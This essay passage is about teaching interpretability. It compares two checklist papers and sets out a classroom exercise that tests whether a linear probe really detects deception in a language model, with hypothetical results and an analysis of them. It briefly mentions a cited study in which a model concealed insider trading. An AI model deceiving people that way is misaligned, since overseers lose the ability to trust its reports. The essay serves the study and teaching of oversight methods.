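Two groups of researchers ended their 2026 position papers with checklists. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask whether a paper defines its goal precisely, whether any experiment could prove its claims wrong, and whether it tests faithfulness in a way that fits the goal. They also ask for a concrete use and a test with the explanation's intended users. Their list of pitfalls includes "visualization as validation".

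Orgad and colleagues start from the decision that an explanation is meant to improve. They recommend that researchers name the problem and the audience, propose an action, try it themselves, and test it in realistic conditions. The method should also beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning without damaging the model's other abilities.

The two lists lead to different judgments about the same work. A probe that detects deception well could satisfy Orgad's team even if the model never uses the signal the probe picks up. Moshkovitz's team would first ask what the probe is supposed to explain. Students might learn more from applying both lists to one paper than from memorizing either.

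A checklist only helps if people answer it honestly. The cancer paper that called its Grad-CAM images compelling evidence would be hard to defend on the falsifiability question, since a poor match with the pathologists' markings didn't change its conclusion. But the researchers could still have ticked the box. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which one in three papers evaluated explanations only with anecdotes. In their own survey, the most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, used by 44.1% of respondents. This comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible, so someone could do it conscientiously and still miss an unfaithful one.

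Neither group reports having tested its checklist. The checklists are also meant for researchers writing papers, so a beginner may need an example of a good answer and a bad one for each question.

### A one-page exercise on a deception probe

The exercise below combines several of these designs. It adapts an experiment from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The team trained probes on simple data, either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or short role-playing scenarios, and tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one in which a model concealed insider trading. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance, but the team still thought that current probes weren't a robust defense against deception.

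For the exercise, a teacher provides saved activations for 2,000 answers, 50 from each of 40 role-playing scenarios. Half the scenarios tempt the model to lie, and 45 of the 50 answers in each of these are deceptive. In the other half, only 5 of 50 are. The sheet could read:

*You may think that a probe with 94% accuracy has learned to detect lying. It may have learned something else. Find out what.*

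1. **Predict.** Write down the lowest accuracy that would convince you that the probe detects deception.
2. **Probe.** Train a linear probe on 25 answers from each scenario and test it on the other 25.
3. **Baseline.** Train a classifier on word counts from the same prompts and answers, without the activations.
4. **Control task.** Give each scenario a random label, the same for all 50 of its answers. Train and test the probe again, using the same split.
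5. **Shifted test.** Run the original probe on 300 answers from new situations: 100 lies that nobody told the model to tell, 100 honest mistakes and 100 honest correct answers.
6. **Conclude.** Write one sentence that a company could truthfully publish about this probe.

Suppose a student gets these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe | 94% correct |
| Word-count baseline | 91% correct |
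| Control task | 97% correct |
| Unprompted lies flagged | 62 of 100 |
| Honest mistakes flagged | 48 of 100 |
| Honest correct answers flagged | 6 of 100 |

The probe's 94% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but only three points above counting words and four points above the 90% that a program would score by recognizing each scenario and giving its usual answer. The control task confirms that the probe could do this, since it learned the scenarios' random labels with 97% accuracy. Its selectivity is therefore 94 − 97 = −3 points.

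The three-point advantage over the baseline is also less solid than a student might assume from the 1,000 answers in the test set. Answers from the same scenario resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to 40 independent cases than to 1,000.

For the control task, each scenario must have answers in both the training and test sets, or no probe could predict the random labels. For the real labels, a good next step is to test the probe on scenarios that were not in the training set, so that it can't succeed by recognizing them.

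Without the honest mistakes in the shifted test, the student would see the probe flag 62 lies and raise only 6 false alarms. Including them brings the total to 116 alarms, of which just over half are lies. The probe seems to respond partly to false statements, whether or not the model is trying to deceive anyone. The student could fairly conclude that the probe caught 62% of unprompted lies in one set of situations but also flagged nearly half of the honest mistakes.

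Everything here runs in minutes on a laptop because the teacher has already done the slow part. Preparing the 300 answers is the hard part, since someone has to decide which false statements are lies. A teacher could have two students label 20 of them independently. If they disagree about five, the class will see why very high accuracy on such data is suspicious.

Nobody has tested this exercise, but a teacher could with one class. Half the students would do the exercise while the other half spent the same time reading about the limits of probes. Later, both groups would get a flawed study of a different probe, and the teacher would count how many flaws each group found, much as Kaur's team did.

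### Objections

The most obvious objection to teaching these limits is that it takes time. An ARENA exercise set takes a day or two, while BlueDot's unit has an hour for five readings. A course that adds an experiment for every caveat will cover fewer topics. Some tests are quick, though. Randomizing a small network's weights and redrawing a heatmap takes a few lines of code, and students can use saved activations for most work with probes. A short course could focus on one method its students are likely to use and give them a reading list for the other methods.

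Moshkovitz's team would object that lack of awareness isn't the main problem. If they are right, teaching caveats will change little as long as reviewers accept papers that ignore them. The objection applies less to exercises than to warnings, because many people in their survey lacked the skill to check an explanation, which a course can teach.

Warnings also go out of date. The expense of training SAEs mattered less to users once Google DeepMind released hundreds of trained ones for anyone to download. The pages from BlueDot Impact and CeSIA are undated, so a reader can't tell which findings were available to the writer. Dating each caveat and naming the model on which researchers observed the problem would help. Tests stay useful longer than warnings because students can repeat them on a new model.

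A lesson on a method's limits should also include a success, because beginners might otherwise conclude that every method is useless. Kirscher's students, for example, see that Grad-CAM misses the planted square but occlusion finds it. People do find good uses for flawed methods. Google DeepMind's researchers used SAE features to discover a flaw in their training data, even though SAE probes had performed worse than they hoped. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about three quarters of respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, though some may have been mistaken.

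Some caveats are themselves disputed. Pimentel's team rejected the reasoning behind control tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld challenged the randomization tests. A student who learns either caveat as settled fact, as one easily could from the University of Washington's slides on saliency maps, repeats the original mistake of treating a contested claim as established.

Teachers can avoid much of this by teaching an experiment's result before its interpretation. For example, both sides accept that when researchers randomized the weights of an image classifier, its guided backpropagation maps barely changed, but they dispute whether this means guided backpropagation is an edge detector. A student who knows the result can follow that argument and run the same test on the method she plans to use.
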